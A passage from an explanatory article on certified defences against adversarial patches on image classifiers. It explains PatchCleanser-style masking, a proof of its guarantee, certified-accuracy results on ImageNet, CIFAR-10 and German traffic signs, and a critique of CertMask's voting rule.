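A physical test also has to measure how often the attack succeeds. Zhu and colleagues printed their patches and photographed them indoors and outdoors, but they show only example pictures, without success rates. A defender can learn from these pictures that the attack can work, but not how reliable it is.

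### Certificates by masking

A certificate gives a lower limit on accuracy because it covers every patch of a stated size, not just those an attack found. PatchCleanser, the masking defence for which Saha and colleagues trained their classifiers, works with any image classifier. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to German traffic signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*.

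For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image, they used 36 square masks of 9×9 pixels, placed 5 pixels apart in a 6×6 grid. Every possible patch then lies completely inside at least one mask. A patch that starts in column 4, for instance, ends in column 8, which is the last column of the first mask. The defence classifies an image as follows:

1. Apply each mask alone and record the 36 predictions. If they all agree, return that label.
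2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For every mask that gave a different label, add each of the other masks in turn. If the label never changes, return it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, return the most common one.

To certify a test image, the defender runs the classifier on the clean image under all 36 single masks and all 630 pairs. If all 666 predictions are correct, no 5×5 patch can make the defence return a wrong label. The proof follows from the one mask, M, that covers the patch. With M in place, the patched and clean images are identical, so the classifier gives the correct label under M alone and under M with any second mask. There are then three cases:

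- If all the single-mask predictions agree, they agree with the one under M, which is correct.
- If a mask gives a wrong minority label, adding M as the second mask brings back the correct label. The wrong label therefore can't pass the second step.
- If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second step because of M. If it is the most common label, the third step returns it.

The table shows certified accuracies in percent. PatchCleanser's ImageNet and CIFAR-10 figures come from the comparison in *CertMask*, and the traffic-sign figures come from Saxena and colleagues.

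| Dataset | Patch, share of image | Network | Clean accuracy with the defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | Vision transformer | 84.1 | 66.4 |
| ImageNet | 2% | Vision transformer | 83.9 | 62.1 |
| ImageNet | 3% | Vision transformer | 83.8 | 59.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | Vision transformer | 98.7 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | ResNet | 97.8 | 78.8 |
| GTSRB, ordinary training | 2.4% | ResNet | 96.1 | 4.8 |
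| GTSRB, mask-aware training | 2.4% | ResNet | 93.7 | 60.0 |

*CertMask* reports a higher figure for its own method, 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, but its published voting rule seems unsound. Its masks cover each patch position exactly six times. When the predictions disagree, the rule returns a class with exactly six votes if there is one, and otherwise the class with the most votes. Suppose there are 30 masks, and the six that cover the patch vote for the true class. If the patch changes 23 of the other 24 votes to one wrong class and leaves one correct, the rule returns the wrong class, which has 23 votes to the true class's seven.

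Without special training, certified accuracy on traffic signs is low because a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the number, and one wrong prediction out of 666 is enough to lose the certificate. With ordinary training, a smaller network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. Mask-aware training trains the classifier on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, with extra weight on the centre, so it learns to use whatever remains visible.

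Saxena and colleagues also attacked the defended ResNet with optimised patches, and it classified 85.7% of the signs correctly. Its accuracy against the best possible 2.4% patch therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. They optimised the patches against the classifier without its masks, so an adaptive attack would probably reduce the upper figure.

On CIFAR-10, the masking defense PatchCleanser guarantees 78.8% accuracy with a ResNet against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Zhong and Liu's patch-trained classifier kept at most 55.9% accuracy against a 5×5 patch, which covers the same share of the image. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because PatchCleanser's network is larger, was pretrained on ImageNet and works on enlarged images. Masking also needs between 36 and 666 passes per image, while a patch-trained classifier needs one.

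The guarantee also covers only one patch that fits inside a mask, so it doesn't cover a larger patch, two separate stickers or a printed shirt. The defender can compute it only for clean test images with known labels, not for a live image that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) works on certificates for such live images.
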